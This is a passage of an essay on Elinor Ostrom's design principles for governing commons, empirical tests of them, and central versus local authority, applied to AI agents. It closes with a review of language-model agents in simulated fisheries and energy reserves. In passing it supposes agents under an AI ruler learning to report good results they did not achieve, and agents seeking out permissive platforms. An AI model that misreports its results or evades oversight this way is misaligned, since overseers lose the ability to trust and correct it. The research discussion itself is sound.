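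A 1933 law limited the nets to the 32 then in use, but officials did not enforce it. A new road and an ice factory then opened the market for fresh fish, and prices rose fourfold in three years. By 1945 there were 71 nets. After repeated petitions from the fishers, a government agent agreed in 1946 to cap the number at 77, and for almost two decades it grew slowly.

In 1964 a local entrepreneur asked his member of parliament for permission to add more nets, and a rival faction leader won the same favour from an opposition candidate. Between them they added 24. The other fishers twice kept these nets out by restarting the order before the new nets' turn came. At the next attempt, in 1966, the two sides fought at sea, and the police stayed for weeks to make sure the new nets were included. By 1971 there were about 100 nets, and the average net was used only seven times that year.

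Ostrom stresses that the fishers understood what was happening and could enforce their own rotation. But they could not enforce a limit on entry against people with political connections.

### Eight principles and how they work

The specific rules differed widely between the lasting institutions, even between neighbouring irrigation systems in Spain, so Ostrom looked for more general features. She found seven that all the lasting cases shared, and an eighth in the larger ones.

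| Principle | What it does |
|---|---|
| The resource and its authorised users have clear boundaries | Stops outsiders from taking what the members save |
| Rules suit local conditions, and people who take more contribute more | Keeps the limits workable and the burden fair |
| Most users can take part in changing the rules | Lets the people who notice a problem fix it |
| Monitors are users themselves or answer to the users | Assures each user that the others are complying |
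| Penalties start small and rise with the seriousness of the offence | Corrects a lapse without driving the offender away |
| Users can settle disputes quickly and cheaply | Prevents quarrels from undermining the rules |
| Governments let the users make their own rules | Prevents a dissatisfied minority from getting the rules overturned |
| In large systems, small groups form part of larger ones | Deals with problems that cross from one group to another |

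Much of Ostrom's explanation depends on monitoring. She borrows the term "quasi-voluntary compliance" from the political scientist Margaret Levi, who used it to describe taxpayers. Most taxpayers pay without direct coercion, but only while they believe that others are paying too and that cheats risk punishment. A farmer who watches a neighbour's water gate learns whether he can still safely obey the rules, so watching is useful even if he catches nobody. Some rules also make watching almost effortless. In Valencia, farmers on a canal take water in turn, and each one waits nearby for the farmer before him to finish.

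Small penalties can work because they remind the offender that others are paying attention. In the Japanese village of Hirano, a guard once found thirty people, including the heads of leading households, cutting poles on common land that was not yet open. They thought the headman had set the opening day too late to save their vegetables. Guards usually took their fines in sake, but this time the offenders had to donate to the village school. The village could also impose much heavier penalties, up to banishment.

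When Ostrom compared the cases, the robust institutions met all the principles that applied to them, and none of the failures met more than three. She rated Alanya as fragile. Its rotation of fishing spots worked well, but nothing limited the number of boats, so it could have failed as Mawelle did.

These comparisons could not prove that the principles cause success. Ostrom derived them from the successful cases, called them speculative, and said that her cases were "in no sense a 'random' sample". Many institutions that collapsed after a few years probably left no records, unlike those that lasted five centuries, so nobody knows how many villages followed all eight principles and still failed.

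### Two larger tests

*A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management* (Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás, 2010) drew 77 cases from 91 later studies. It split three of Ostrom's eight principles in two, making eleven, and recorded whether each was present and whether the community had managed its resource successfully over the long term. For each of the eleven, the cases that fitted Ostrom's account outnumbered those that did not by at least two to one. The figures below leave out cases with too little information.

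| Principle | Present among successes | Present among failures |
|---|---|---|
| Clear membership | 31 of 33 | 8 of 30 |
| Contributions in proportion to benefits | 11 of 12 | 1 of 10 |
| Users can change the rules | 20 of 26 | 7 of 23 |
| Monitoring of any kind | 32 of 35 | 10 of 28 |
| Monitors accountable to the users | 27 of 29 | 1 of 9 |
| Graduated penalties | 13 of 17 | 7 of 19 |
| Government recognition of the right to organise | 28 of 31 | 13 of 20 |
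| Small groups within larger ones | 27 of 31 | 13 of 20 |

More than a third of the failures had monitors, but only one of nine had monitors who answered to the users. Official recognition and nested groups were also common among failures, so they may help but not be enough. Some of these numbers are very small. Field researchers may also have been more likely to record features Ostrom had taught them to look for.

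Cause and effect can also run the other way. One study of Indian forests found that forests guarded for more months of the year were in better condition. Another, covering 95 forests, found that guarded forests were in worse condition, and its authors thought villagers had hired the guards because the forests were already in poor condition.

In *Explaining success and failure in the commons* (2016), Baggio, Barnett and colleagues recoded 69 of the same cases to see which combinations of principles went with success. Successful communities averaged 8.7 of the eleven principles, and unsuccessful ones 4.3. Among communities with fewer than six, 30% of irrigation systems, 20% of forests and no fisheries succeeded. Among those with more than nine, at least 83% of each type succeeded. Baggio and colleagues concluded that one can tell very little about success from the presence or absence of a single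 principle.

The combinations also varied with the resource. Clear membership mattered more for mobile resources such as tuna, and monitoring mattered more for stationary ones such as forests and canals. Rules suited to local conditions and contributions proportional to benefits were important everywhere. If this carries over to AI agents, groups that share computing time on one platform should put monitoring first, while groups that compete for customers across many platforms should focus more on clear membership.

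The cases came from the earlier review, so this was not an independent replication. Only 27 of the 69 cases had complete information, and the gaps were worst for fisheries. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis twice, counting every principle with missing data first as absent and then as present. They also used a broader definition of success that excluded communities with serious conflict or distrust. Good institutions may reduce conflict, but they may also be easier to build in communities that are already peaceful.

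Critics have mostly objected to applying the principles too rigidly. Cox and colleagues cite herders in the Sahel, who have overlapping territories and negotiate access as they need it. Villagers in a district of Zimbabwe preferred long negotiations to penalties, and relied on family ties, shared labour and church groups to keep people cooperating. A community may not need formal sanctions if it has ties like these, which a group of strangers lacks.

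### Talking, punishing and moving

Experiments can separate causes that are hard to tell apart in the field. Hobbes thought promises were worthless without a sword to enforce them. Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992) tested this in the laboratory in *Covenants with and without a Sword*. Their subjects repeatedly decided how much to invest in a shared resource, whose returns fell if the group used it too heavily. In some groups, members could talk, either once or repeatedly. In others, they could fine each other but not talk, and in the rest they talked once and could then fine each other.

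*Design Principles of Robust Property Rights Institutions* (Ostrom, 2008) summarises the laboratory evidence. Anonymous subjects who could not communicate overused the shared resource, but subjects who talked face to face did not. Fines alone helped much less than talking, because subjects spent so much on punishing each other. Groups that talked and then chose their own system of fines did best, and they rarely had to fine anyone.

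The fishery with five agents shows why punishment can be so wasteful. Suppose an agent can give up 1 tonne of its own fish to destroy 2 tonnes of another's. If the four restrained agents each do this to the one that took 5 tonnes too many, they give up 4 tonnes and destroy 8. The group loses 12 tonnes in response to an excess that lost it 5. Punishment is worth having only if it is rare, and it is rare if everyone knows the rule and expects the others to follow it.

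People may also move to a group with penalties. In a 2006 experiment, the economist Özgür Gürerk and two colleagues let people choose repeatedly between a group whose members could punish each other and a group without punishment. Most started in the group without punishment. Free riding spread there, and eventually almost everyone moved to the other group, where people contributed much more. The stricter group won, unlike the country that taxed its agents and was outgrown, probably because its members kept the benefits of their own contributions. If the benefits had gone to both groups equally, people would have had less reason to move.

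Elinor Ostrom and her colleagues had earlier studied police departments, partly to test the reformers' case for merging metropolitan governments. Around Indianapolis, they compared neighbourhoods policed by small suburban departments with similar neighbourhoods policed by the much larger city force. Residents of the small jurisdictions generally reported equal or better service. Later work in other cities found that small departments could handle patrols well, while crime laboratories benefited from larger scale. Similar neighbourhoods can still differ in ways that researchers miss, and small departments could borrow services from larger neighbours. But the studies are good evidence against assuming that one size is best for every task.

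### How much these groups needed the state

In the lasting irrigation systems and mountain commons, no outside authority helped enforce the rules from day to day. But the users needed governments to leave them alone. When Nepal nationalised its forests, villagers thought they had lost control of them and began to overuse them. In 1978 the government started returning forests to the villages, with encouraging results.

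Other groups needed active help. Several groundwater basins near Los Angeles were at risk because everyone with a well could pump from them. The users negotiated limits among themselves, but a court made the settlement binding, public agencies supplied much of the geological information, and the state legislature gave the users a legal basis for new water districts. Ostrom strongly doubts that they would have succeeded without this support.

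Users in the nearby Mojave Desert had the same courts and laws but failed. Their water agency tried to settle rights for the whole region at once, although the region contained fifteen basins and people disagreed about whether some of them were overused. The successful users had started with separate basins and built larger arrangements later.

This evidence counts against the idea that groups of AI agents could manage with no background authority. Mawelle is also a warning about what such an authority might do if one party can influence it. The evidence does not settle the dispute between supporters of a limited centre and supporters of many centres, because the Californian users had a state above them, but that state was divided among courts, agencies and local governments.

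### Which conditions hold for AI agents

Ostrom thought that a group's ability to govern itself depended on its circumstances. She expected users to adopt better rules more readily if most of them agreed that they would otherwise suffer, if a change would affect them in similar ways, and if they cared about the future. It would also help if the change took little effort or expense, and if the users trusted one another and belonged to a small, stable group. Some of these conditions look easier for AI agents to meet than for villagers, and others look much harder.

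| Condition | AI agents compared with villagers | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap monitoring | Better on a shared platform | Software can log every transaction |
| Easy communication | Better for exchanging offers | Messages are fast and cheap |
| Stable membership | Worse | Owners can copy, rename or replace agents |
| A stake in the future | Worse for the agent, varies for the owner | An agent may exist for a single task |
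| Similar interests | Probably worse | Agents differ widely in ability and purpose |
| Little harm to outsiders | Often worse | Agents can affect people far beyond the group |
| Trust and concern for reputation | Unknown | It is unclear what an agent's promise is worth |
| Time to learn by trial and error | Unknown | Agents can test rules quickly, but conditions may also change quickly |
| A tolerant authority above | Unknown | Platforms and governments are still deciding what to allow |

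The advantage in monitoring may be smaller than it looks. A marketplace that logs every transaction has monitors, but those monitors answer to the company that runs the marketplace. In the cases that Cox and colleagues reviewed, monitors' accountability to the users distinguished successes from failures better than monitoring alone did. To follow the example of the commons that lasted, the agents' owners would need access to the logs and the power to replace whoever inspects them. The owners might resist sharing the logs because they could reveal their business to competitors.

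Membership is harder, but human communities have faced a similar problem. In the Japanese villages, rights to the common land belonged to households, so a large family gained nothing from its size. A household could not split in two without the village's permission. Counting owners instead of agents would work the same way, but someone would have to find out who really owned each agent. The villagers of Törbel could rely on personal knowledge for this, while an open network of agents would need records that strangers could trust.

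An agent's stake in the future depends largely on its owner. Ostrom contrasts local fishers, who hope their grandchildren will fish in the same waters, with the operators of large trawlers, who can move along the coast when the fish run out. An owner whose agents can switch platforms in seconds is like the trawler operator, while one whose business depends on a single platform is more like the local fisher. Deposits that owners would lose on leaving could strengthen their tie to a platform.

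Large differences between agents could prevent agreement even if they all had long-term owners. At Bodrum, a Turkish fishery that failed, small boats competed with trawlers, charter boats, spear-fishers and amateurs, and any limit would have favoured some over others. A local cooperative tried to mediate but had disappeared by 1983. AI agents might face the same problem in a market where a few very capable agents could always do better without limits.

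Experiments can show whether talk and penalties affect AI agents as they affect people, but an hour of success doesn't show that a group can last. A convincing test would give many groups a shared resource such as computing time, with agents from several owners in each group. Researchers would choose at random which groups operated under the principles. They would let owners copy their agents, replace them and leave, and let a newcomer seek help from whoever ran the platform, as the entrepreneur did at Mawelle. The principles would transfer to AI agents if the groups that had them kept the resource in better condition than the other groups did, even after every original agent had gone. If those groups did no better, or if one owner with enough copies could usually defeat them, the human evidence would be a poor guide to AI agents.

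## Where central authority did better

Elinor Ostrom chose to study pastures and canals whose users could harm one another but not outsiders. Many groups do harm outsiders, and a group can do so while governing itself well by its own standards. Much of the evidence for central authority comes from such cases.

### Local tastes against spillovers

The economist Wallace Oates set out the trade-off between central and local provision in *Fiscal Federalism* (1972). His decentralisation theorem compares local choice with a central government that gives every district the same level of a public good. If local provision costs no more and no benefit or harm crosses a district border, people are at least as well off when each district gets the level that suits it.

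Suppose two districts must decide how strictly to inspect factories. One wants level 2, the other wants level 6, and each suffers a loss equal to the square of the difference between the actual level and the level it wants. A uniform level of 4 produces a total loss of 4 + 4 = 8. If each district chooses its own level, the total loss is zero, provided that inspections in one district don't affect the other.

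If inspections also keep the neighbour's air clean, the districts still choose 2 and 6, because neither counts the benefit to its neighbour. But higher levels of inspection would be better for the two together.

| Benefit to the neighbour per level | Best levels for both together | Loss under local choice | Loss under the best uniform level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 and 6 | 0 | 8 |
| 2 | 3 and 7 | 2 | 8 |
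| 4 | 4 and 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 6 | 5 and 9 | 18 | 8 |

The centre does better once the loss from ignored spillovers exceeds 8. If the districts had wanted 3 and 5, the loss from uniformity would have been only 2, so a much smaller spillover would have justified a centre.

A centre can also pay for good behaviour instead of ordering it. In the last row, it could give each district 6 for every level of inspection. The districts would then choose 5 and 9 themselves, and the loss would disappear, apart from the cost of raising the money. The centre would need to know the value of the spillover, but not what each district wanted. Matching grants work this way, and Agrawal, Brueckner and Brülhart (2024) describe them as a remedy for spillovers in *Fiscal Federalism in the Twenty-First Century*. They also discuss models in which neighbours solve the problem by paying each other voluntarily, but suspect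 that these are exceptions.

Oates's result depends on the central government setting the same policy everywhere. Sigman (2004), in *Transboundary Spillovers and Decentralization of Environmental Policies*, notes that a central government could vary its policy from place to place, but may find this politically difficult and may know less than local officials. An AI ruler might know enough to set 5 in one district and 9 in the other. That would remove the loss from uniform policy, though people would still have to trust the ruler to use its knowledge for their benefit.

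According to *Revisiting the "Decentralization Theorem"* (2007), larger spillovers can favour local choice rather than central control if local governments would spend more on a public good than the centre would, because residents also benefit from their neighbours' higher spending.

### What happened when governments multiplied

Between 1980 and 2000, the number of counties in Brazil rose from 3,991 to 5,507 as districts broke away to govern themselves. The new borders allowed researchers to compare the same stretch of river before and after a split. Lipscomb and Mobarak (2017) made this comparison in *Decentralization and Pollution Spillovers*, using 5,989 measurements from all eight of the country's major river basins.

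Brazilian counties influence pollution mainly by deciding where people may build homes without proper sewers. If a mayor allows such homes near the point where a river leaves the county, the sewage flows past another county's voters rather than the mayor's own. Pollution rose by 1.5 to 3% for each kilometre a river flowed towards the border where it left the county, and by about 3% for each additional border it crossed. For a typical monitoring station, splitting a county in a way that added a border and moved the nearest exit from 6 kilometres away to 3 raised pollution by about 9%, which brought the water close to being unfit for recreation.

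Counties that split may differ from those that do not, for instance by growing faster. Lipscomb and Mobarak allowed for existing trends at each location and also compared large and small border changes among the counties that split. They found no such pattern in the years before a split, or in measures of soil erosion, which a mayor can hardly relocate within a county.

The study measures one cost of splitting, not its benefits. It also does not compare central rule with no central rule, because state and national governments set minimum environmental standards for all these counties throughout. Having a higher authority is evidently not enough to remove a spillover.

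Some river basins had committees in which counties, higher levels of government and water users negotiated. Pollution rose by 2.1% per kilometre towards the exit border where there was no committee, compared with 0.3% where there was one. But only 339 of the measurements came from places with committees, and the difference could be due to chance. Lipscomb and Mobarak call it suggestive. If the difference is real, giving the parties a place to negotiate may achieve much of what a central authority would.

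Brazil's Congress also made it harder to create new local governments, though it was concerned about how quickly municipalities were splitting, not about the rivers. *Is there an economic payoff from creating new local governments?* (2026) describes a 1996 constitutional amendment that centralised approval and required evidence that a new municipality could support itself, which effectively stopped the splits. A central authority with limited powers could similarly decide who may open a new platform for AI agents, while leaving each platform to run itself.

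Under the US Clean Water Act of 1972, the central government set the standards and states could take over enforcement. States gained authority over pollution permits at different times. Sigman followed 501 river stations from 1973 to 1995 and compared each station with itself over time. An index of water quality was 4% lower downstream of states that had taken over enforcement. The environmental damage was roughly $17 million in 1983, which is small for a whole country, so this spillover alone would not justify giving up much local flexibility.

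The federal government could in principle take back a state's authority, but doing so was slow and expensive. When Arkansas refused to impose some federal limits on municipal sewage, the regional federal office called taking over the programme unrealistic. A central body that lets AI platforms enforce its rules could face the same problem if it lacks the staff or systems to take over enforcement.

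Evidence from rivers that cross national borders is weaker. *International Spillovers and Water Quality in Rivers* (2001) compared international rivers with domestic ones and found that free riding may raise pollution substantially, but the estimates changed after controlling for other differences between countries. Olmstead and Sigman (2015), in *Damming the Commons*, found that countries build more dams at sites some distance upstream of a foreign country. They also found some evidence that water treaties and finance from multinational lenders reduce this effect.

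### Permission from one authority or from all

Indonesia's forests show another way additional governments can cause harm. After President Suharto fell in 1998, the country gave much more power to its districts, and many split. On the main forest islands, the number of districts grew from 189 in 2000 to 312 in 2008. *The Political Economy of Deforestation in the Tropics* (Burgess, Hansen and colleagues, 2012) compared provinces whose districts split at different times, using satellite images to measure forest loss because official figures miss illegal logging. Each additional district raised a province's rate of deforestation by 3.85% immediately and 8.22% after three years. Logging also rose in zones where all logging was illegal.

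District officials control logging permits and can sell illegal ones for bribes. Burgess and colleagues explain the increase with Cournot's model of competition, in which each seller decides how much to sell while taking the others' sales as given. Suppose timber sells at a price of 100 minus the number of truckloads on the market, and cutting it costs nothing. One district would sell 50 truckloads at a price of 50 and earn 2,500. Two competing districts would sell about 67 in total and earn about 2,200 between them. Five would sell about 83 in total and earn about 1,400 between them. Each additional district also lowered local timber prices by 3.3%, as the model predicts.

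In the model, a logger needs only one district's permission. If a truck needed a permit from every district on its route, more districts could mean higher total bribes and less logging. Similarly, having more platforms makes it easier for an AI agent to find a permissive one, if an agent rejected by one platform can do the same work on another. Dangerous actions that need approval from several bodies become harder as more bodies are added, although useful actions may be blocked too.

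The Indonesian evidence does not support a return to Suharto's rule. Under his regime, the central forestry ministry gave most logging concessions to a small group of companies close to the leadership. The satellite data begin in 2001, so they cannot show whether the forests fared better under central control. In the model, a single seller limits logging only to keep the price high, and would cut more if that were more profitable.

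Hatfield and Kosec's *Local Environmental Quality and Inter-jurisdictional Spillovers* found that American metropolitan areas with more local governments had dirtier air, and estimated that this lowered house prices by at least 3%. To isolate the effect of having more governments, the study used differences in their number that stem from terrain. Terrain also affects how air moves, so the result depends on separating that effect from the effect of the number of governments. The result is compatible with the finding that small police departments around Indianapolis served their residents well, because residents can see how their own police treat them but have less reason to care where the smoke from their factories goes.

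For AI agents, the closest parallel is a platform that carefully checks how agents treat its own customers and ignores what they do elsewhere. Fraud and spam would then end up outside the platform, like the sewage. Researchers could test this by recording complaints from inside and outside a platform before and after it split up or handed over enforcement. If outside complaints rose while inside ones did not, the evidence from rivers would apply to agents too. But agents might behave the same way everywhere because they run on the same models, in which case the borders between platforms would matter less.

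### How central the famous successes were

Historical cases have higher stakes but no control groups, and people remember them partly because they succeeded. Most combined a central limit or goal with a good deal of local choice.

| Case | At the centre | Left to others |
|---|---|---|
| Smallpox eradication | Goals, vaccine standards, reporting, certification | National governments ran the campaigns |
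| US Federal Reserve | Power to create money and lend it in a panic | Regional reserve banks made many early lending decisions |
| US Constitution | Federal taxes, defence, trade between states | States kept most domestic law |
| Montreal Protocol | Timetables for ending the use of ozone-destroying chemicals | Each country chose how to comply |
| US sulphur dioxide cap | Total emissions, monitoring, fines | Power plants chose whether to cut or to buy permits |

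Only the American institutions were backed by a government that could compel obedience. The World Health Organization could not order any country to vaccinate. When it stepped up its campaign against smallpox in 1967, the disease still infected more than ten million people a year. The last natural infection occurred in Somalia in 1977. The United States and the Soviet Union both contributed heavily to the campaign, even though they were rivals.

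Some of the smallpox campaign's best ideas came from the field. In Nigeria in 1966, a team that was short of vaccine vaccinated only the people around each outbreak, and this worked so well that other countries adopted it. The same organisation had launched a much more uniform campaign against malaria in 1955, mostly by spraying houses with insecticide, and gave up the goal of worldwide eradication in 1969. The comparison shows that a central plan was not enough. It does not prove that flexibility defeated smallpox, because malaria was a harder target, carried by mosquitoes and without a vaccine.

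The panic of 1907 is a stronger argument for a centre with power. American banks had formed private clearing houses, which settled payments between members and issued emergency certificates that members could use in place of cash. In October 1907 depositors rushed to withdraw money from the Knickerbocker Trust, a large New York institution outside the clearing house. The banker J. P. Morgan organised rescues and the Treasury deposited public money, but banks in much of the country still restricted withdrawals. The panic had spread through institutions that the clearing house was not set up to protect. A central bank can lend to a wider range of institutions and create the money it lends. Congress founded the Federal Reserve in 1913.

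Yet about 9,000 American banks failed between 1930 and 1933, with the Federal Reserve in place. Milton Friedman and Anna Schwartz argued in *A Monetary History of the United States* (1963) that under the system that preceded the Fed, banks would probably have restricted withdrawals early and prevented many of the later failures. A 2009 study by Gary Richardson and William Troost compared two parts of Mississippi, one served by the Atlanta reserve bank, which lent to troubled banks, and the other by the St. Louis reserve bank, which was much more reluctant to lend. In the crisis of late 1930, banks in Atlanta's part survived at a higher rate. Emergency lending therefore seems to have worked, and having several reserve banks kept one bank's mistake from affecting the whole state.

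Under the Articles of Confederation, which bound the American states from 1781, Congress could ask the states for money but could not tax, and it received less than half of what it asked for. Amending the Articles required all thirteen states, so Rhode Island alone could block a 5% import duty in 1782, and New York's conditions later defeated another attempt. Buchanan and Tullock described this drawback of requiring unanimity. The drafters of the new Constitution avoided it by letting their plan take effect once nine states had ratified. The new government could tax, and it soon restored its credit.

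But the states had won a war under the Articles and agreed on how to govern the territory north of the Ohio River. Many of the gloomiest accounts of the 1780s come from people who wanted a stronger government, and historians still disagree about how badly the economy was doing. The new union also protected slavery, and about seventy years later it broke down in civil war.

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 almost ended production of the main ozone-depleting chemicals without a world government. Members agreed to restrict trade in the controlled chemicals with countries that stayed out, which made staying out costly. Richer members later set up a fund to help poorer ones comply, and every United Nations member state eventually joined. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned chemical, CFC-11, had unexpectedly risen. Other researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China,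 and the emissions then fell. The task was easier than many, since industry could develop substitutes at a reasonable cost and rich countries stood to gain a great deal from protecting the ozone layer.

The sulphur dioxide programme is closer to the fishery with a ruler. In 1990 Congress decided to cut power plants' emissions to about half their 1980 level and let the plants trade permits under the cap. Suppose one plant can remove a tonne for $100 and another for $500. If the first removes an extra tonne and sells the permit this frees up to the second for $300, both gain $200 and total emissions stay the same. Monitors in the chimneys and automatic fines made the limit credible. Emissions fell at lower cost than many had expected, partly because railway deregulation had made low-sulphur coal cheaper. One weakness was that the national cap did not control where the pollution fell.

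### When centralising did harm

After Nepal nationalised its forests in 1957, villagers began to overuse them. Nationalisation had weakened the villagers' reasons to watch the forests, and the state did not have enough guards to do it instead.

Later evidence from Nepal supports this. Johan Oldekop and colleagues (2019) compared areas with and without community forest management, using records of more than 18,000 community forests. They estimated that community management reduced deforestation by 37% and poverty by about 4%. Communities chose whether to take part, so unmeasured differences between them may explain some of these reductions. Ostrom (2009), in *Beyond Markets and States*, also cites large studies of irrigation in Nepal to challenge the presumption that governments always manage resources better than users do.

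A much worse failure followed China's Great Leap Forward, the campaign that moved peasants into communes in 1958. Local officials reported inflated harvests, the state took grain based on unrealistic expectations, and tens of millions of people died in the famine of 1959 to 1961. Xin Meng, Nancy Qian and Pierre Yared (2015) found that rural regions producing more food per person had higher death rates. They argue that the government set its grain quotas in advance and could not adjust them when harvests fell, so it took too much from the productive regions.

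An AI ruler could receive false reports too, however quickly it collected them. If it rewarded the agents under it for good results, they might learn to report good results even when they hadn't achieved them. Independent inspectors or a free press might help.

### Weakest links, best efforts and totals

In *Why Cooperate?* (2007), the economist Scott Barrett distinguishes global problems by whose effort decides the outcome. Eradicating a disease is a weakest-link task, because the disease can return from the last country that still has it. Deflecting an asteroid depends on the best single effort, since one successful mission saves everybody. Limiting climate change depends mainly on the total effort, because a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same harm wherever it comes from.

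Suppose five countries make efforts of 9, 9, 9, 9 and 2. If only the best effort counts, they achieve 9 and the fifth country does not matter. If the total counts, they achieve 38, and the other four could make up for the fifth by each doing slightly more. If only the weakest effort counts, they achieve 2, and more effort by the other four does not help.

These differences help explain when a central authority is worth having. A best-effort task may need only one capable party, which leaves the questions of who pays and who may object. A task that depends on everyone's combined effort invites free riding, so it benefits from a shared limit or price, but it can succeed without perfect compliance. The sulphur dioxide cap is a national example. A weakest-link task needs everyone to do their part, so it is the strongest case for an authority that nobody can escape.

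Even then, a central authority may not need much force. Every country gained from the end of smallpox and mostly needed money, vaccine and skilled help to do its part. Coercion matters when the participant holding back the whole effort is able to comply but unwilling.

The clearest weakest-link problem among AI hazards would arise if any agent could release something catastrophic, such as an engineered virus that nobody could contain. Suppose 1,000 operators run such agents, and each independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a release in a given year. The chance of at least one release that year is then about 9.5%. If one operator is careless and has a 10% chance instead, the total rises to about 19%, and making all the others perfectly safe would only lower it to 10%.

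Competition between platforms would be dangerous here for the same reason as in Indonesia's forests. An operator turned away by several platforms would need only one to accept it. The local variety that Oates valued would also matter little compared with the spillover. So this hazard is a reason for a rule that covers everyone, with inspection and the power to stop violators.

This does not mean the same authority should control anything else. A limited central authority might regulate only the equipment and materials needed to make a virus, and leave the agents' other business alone. The authority could also cause a catastrophe itself. If it removed all the operators' risks but had a 10% chance of doing so each year, people would be slightly worse off than with the 1,000 careful operators.

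Congestion on a shared computing service is a different kind of hazard. Suppose 1,000 agents each send 10 requests a minute to a service that can handle 8,000. If 900 of them cut back to 7 and the other 100 ignore the rule, the total falls from 10,000 to 7,300, which the service can handle. A charge for each request, or a cap with tradable permits, would solve most of the problem and let agents with urgent work send more. The service's owner could do this alone, without any authority over the rest of the economy. Where many owners share the service, they could agree on the charge themselves if they met enough of Ostrom's conditions for success.

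Better defences could move a hazard from one kind to the other. If hospitals detected a new virus within days and a vaccine followed quickly, a single release might cause a local outbreak instead of a global catastrophe. The outcome would depend more on the total effort countries put into detection and treatment, and less on the most careless operator. Before giving a central authority power over every agent, people would therefore need to know whether anyone could contain a release. Exercises in which one team simulates an outbreak and another tries to stop it could provide some evidence, especially if the defenders did not know when or where it would begin.

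## Whether AI agents can make and keep rules for a shared resource

Companies that share a computing service could agree on limits without a central authority, but only if their agents can make sensible rules and stick to them. Since 2024, researchers have tested this by letting groups of language-model agents manage simulated fisheries, common funds and energy reserves.

### How groups do without rules

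Much of this work builds on GovSim, a simulation that Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Cooperate or Collapse*. In its fishery scenario, five agents share a lake with the same numbers as the five owners' waters. Each month, the agents choose their catches privately, then see what everybody took and discuss it. They can make promises, but nothing enforces them. A run lasts 12 months unless the stock falls below 5 tonnes, which permanently ends the fishery. GovSim also has pasture and river-pollution scenarios that use the same arithmetic.

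Most of the 15 models failed badly. The best, GPT-4o, kept the resource going for the full year in only 53% of its runs, and several models never got past the first month. Piatti and colleagues think the agents could not work out the combined effect of their catches, since they did much better when the prompt spelled out what would happen if everyone took too much. Conversation also helped, reducing overuse by 21%. But when a newcomer that cared only about its own profit joined four GPT-4o agents that had already shared the resource for three months, the share of runs that lasted the year fell to 33%.

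Newer models rarely make such crude mistakes. Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, tested eight of them and found that a single agent almost never took more than the whole group's sustainable catch. Groups could still overfish together, and results varied widely between models. In Rehm's version of the fishery, each agent needs 7 tonnes a round to survive. All five groups of GPT-5.4 Mini got through 12 rounds without losing an agent, apparently because each agent took exactly the 7 tonnes it needed. All five groups of Claude Haiku 4.5 ruined the fishery, after fewer than three rounds on average.

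In *Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026), four copies of one model drew on a shared energy reserve for 24 rounds without being able to talk to each other. Each was instructed to keep its own supply going, and together they needed 11 kilowatt-hours a round from the reserve. They kept the reserve healthy when it could replace at least that much each round, but drained it in 29 of 30 runs when it could replace only about 9.

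The agents could have avoided this by switching off some of their demand or putting more energy in. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated that even selfish agents would have preserved the reserve if they had valued later rounds enough, so the failure seems to be due to short-sightedness as much as selfishness. Almost all the shortages came in the second half of the runs and affected the same agents that had drained the reserve.

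Larger groups may do worse still. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked three models to write both selfish strategies and strategies meant to benefit the group for several games. They then simulated 512 users who tended to copy the model and attitude of anyone earning more. On a scale from the worst possible total (0%) to the best (100%), users sharing a resource ended up at 91% in groups of 4 and 15% in groups of 64. In a game about contributing to a common fund, the figures were 65% and 4%.

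Luck helps small groups here. If half the agents care about the group, one in 16 groups of four will consist entirely of such agents, and it will do so well that others copy it. A group of 64 will almost always include selfish agents, who earn more than the members who care about the group. But these agents were anonymous, could not communicate and had no way to make rules. The result therefore describes the problem that institutions would have to solve in a large group, but does not test whether they could.

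### Laws written as code

Rehm's main experiment, GovSim-SelfGovern, lets the agents write laws as short computer programs. After each round of fishing and discussion, every agent may propose one. A law might cap catches, fine agents that exceed the cap, move fish between the agents' savings and a common treasury, or remove a member. A checker tests the program on a copy of the game. If the program breaks the game's rules, for instance by creating fish from nothing, the agent that proposed it gets up to two chances to repair it. The agents then see a one-sentence summary and a preview of the law's immediate effects, and they vote. A law that wins a majority runs automatically every round until the agents repeal it, so no agent has to give anything up to enforce it.

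An agent that cannot cover its 7 tonnes from its catch and savings drops out permanently. Rehm counts a run as a success if it lasts all 12 rounds and nobody drops out this way, so a group that removes some members by law can still succeed.

The experiment compared groups with and without laws in three lakes. The first lake stayed rich. The second shrank until it could not quite feed everyone, but the early surplus was just enough to cover the shortfall. The third shrank until it could feed only four agents.

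| Lake | Sustainable catch by the end | Five agents' needs | Success without laws | Success with laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plenty of fish | 50 | 35 | 52.5% | 75.0% |
| Barely enough | 32.5 | 35 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Too few | 28 | 35 | 0% | 2.5% |

Each percentage comes from 40 runs, five for each of the eight models, so the improvement with plenty of fish was from 21 successes to 30. If laws had no effect, a difference at least this large would occur by chance about 3.5% of the time. But Rehm made six such comparisons, and correcting for that raises the figure to 21%, which is too high to rule out luck. Much of the gain also came from one model, Claude Haiku 4.5, which went from no successes to four out of five. Without it, the average improvement would have been about 14 points instead of 22.5. Mistral Small 4 did worse with laws.

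In the poorest lake, laws made almost no difference. Rehm then tried three changes there, one at a time.

| Change in the poorest lake | Success | How groups succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None (majority vote) | 2.5% | One group removed four members |
| Longer reasoning before proposing and deciding | 27.5% | All 11 removed members |
| A treasury that starts with 100 tonnes | 27.5% | 10 of 11 kept all five members |
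| One agent can enact laws alone | 15.0% | Six groups, from only two models |

The treasury made the task much easier. Five agents need 35 tonnes of fish a round and the shrunken lake yields 28, so the treasury's 100 tonnes could cover the shortfall of 7 in all 12 rounds, with some left over. But the agents still had to pass a law to hand out the fish and avoid overfishing in the meantime, and nearly three-quarters of the groups failed.

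Single rulers enacted every proposal to remove members, but their groups did not do reliably better than groups that voted. Four of the six successes came from Qwen 3.5 122B and two from Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rulers also enacted few laws, at 3.3 per run, compared with 3.7 under majority vote and 10.6 in the groups that reasoned for longer. Rehm suggests testing a ruler that also reasons for longer, since the single rulers' poor record may reflect how few laws they enacted.

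### Why agents voted down the laws they needed

Without a treasury, a group at the poorest lake must shrink, build up savings early or let someone starve. Across the three lakes, 17% of the agents' proposals were laws that would immediately remove a named agent. Only 1.6% of these passed, compared with 35% of proposed catch limits.

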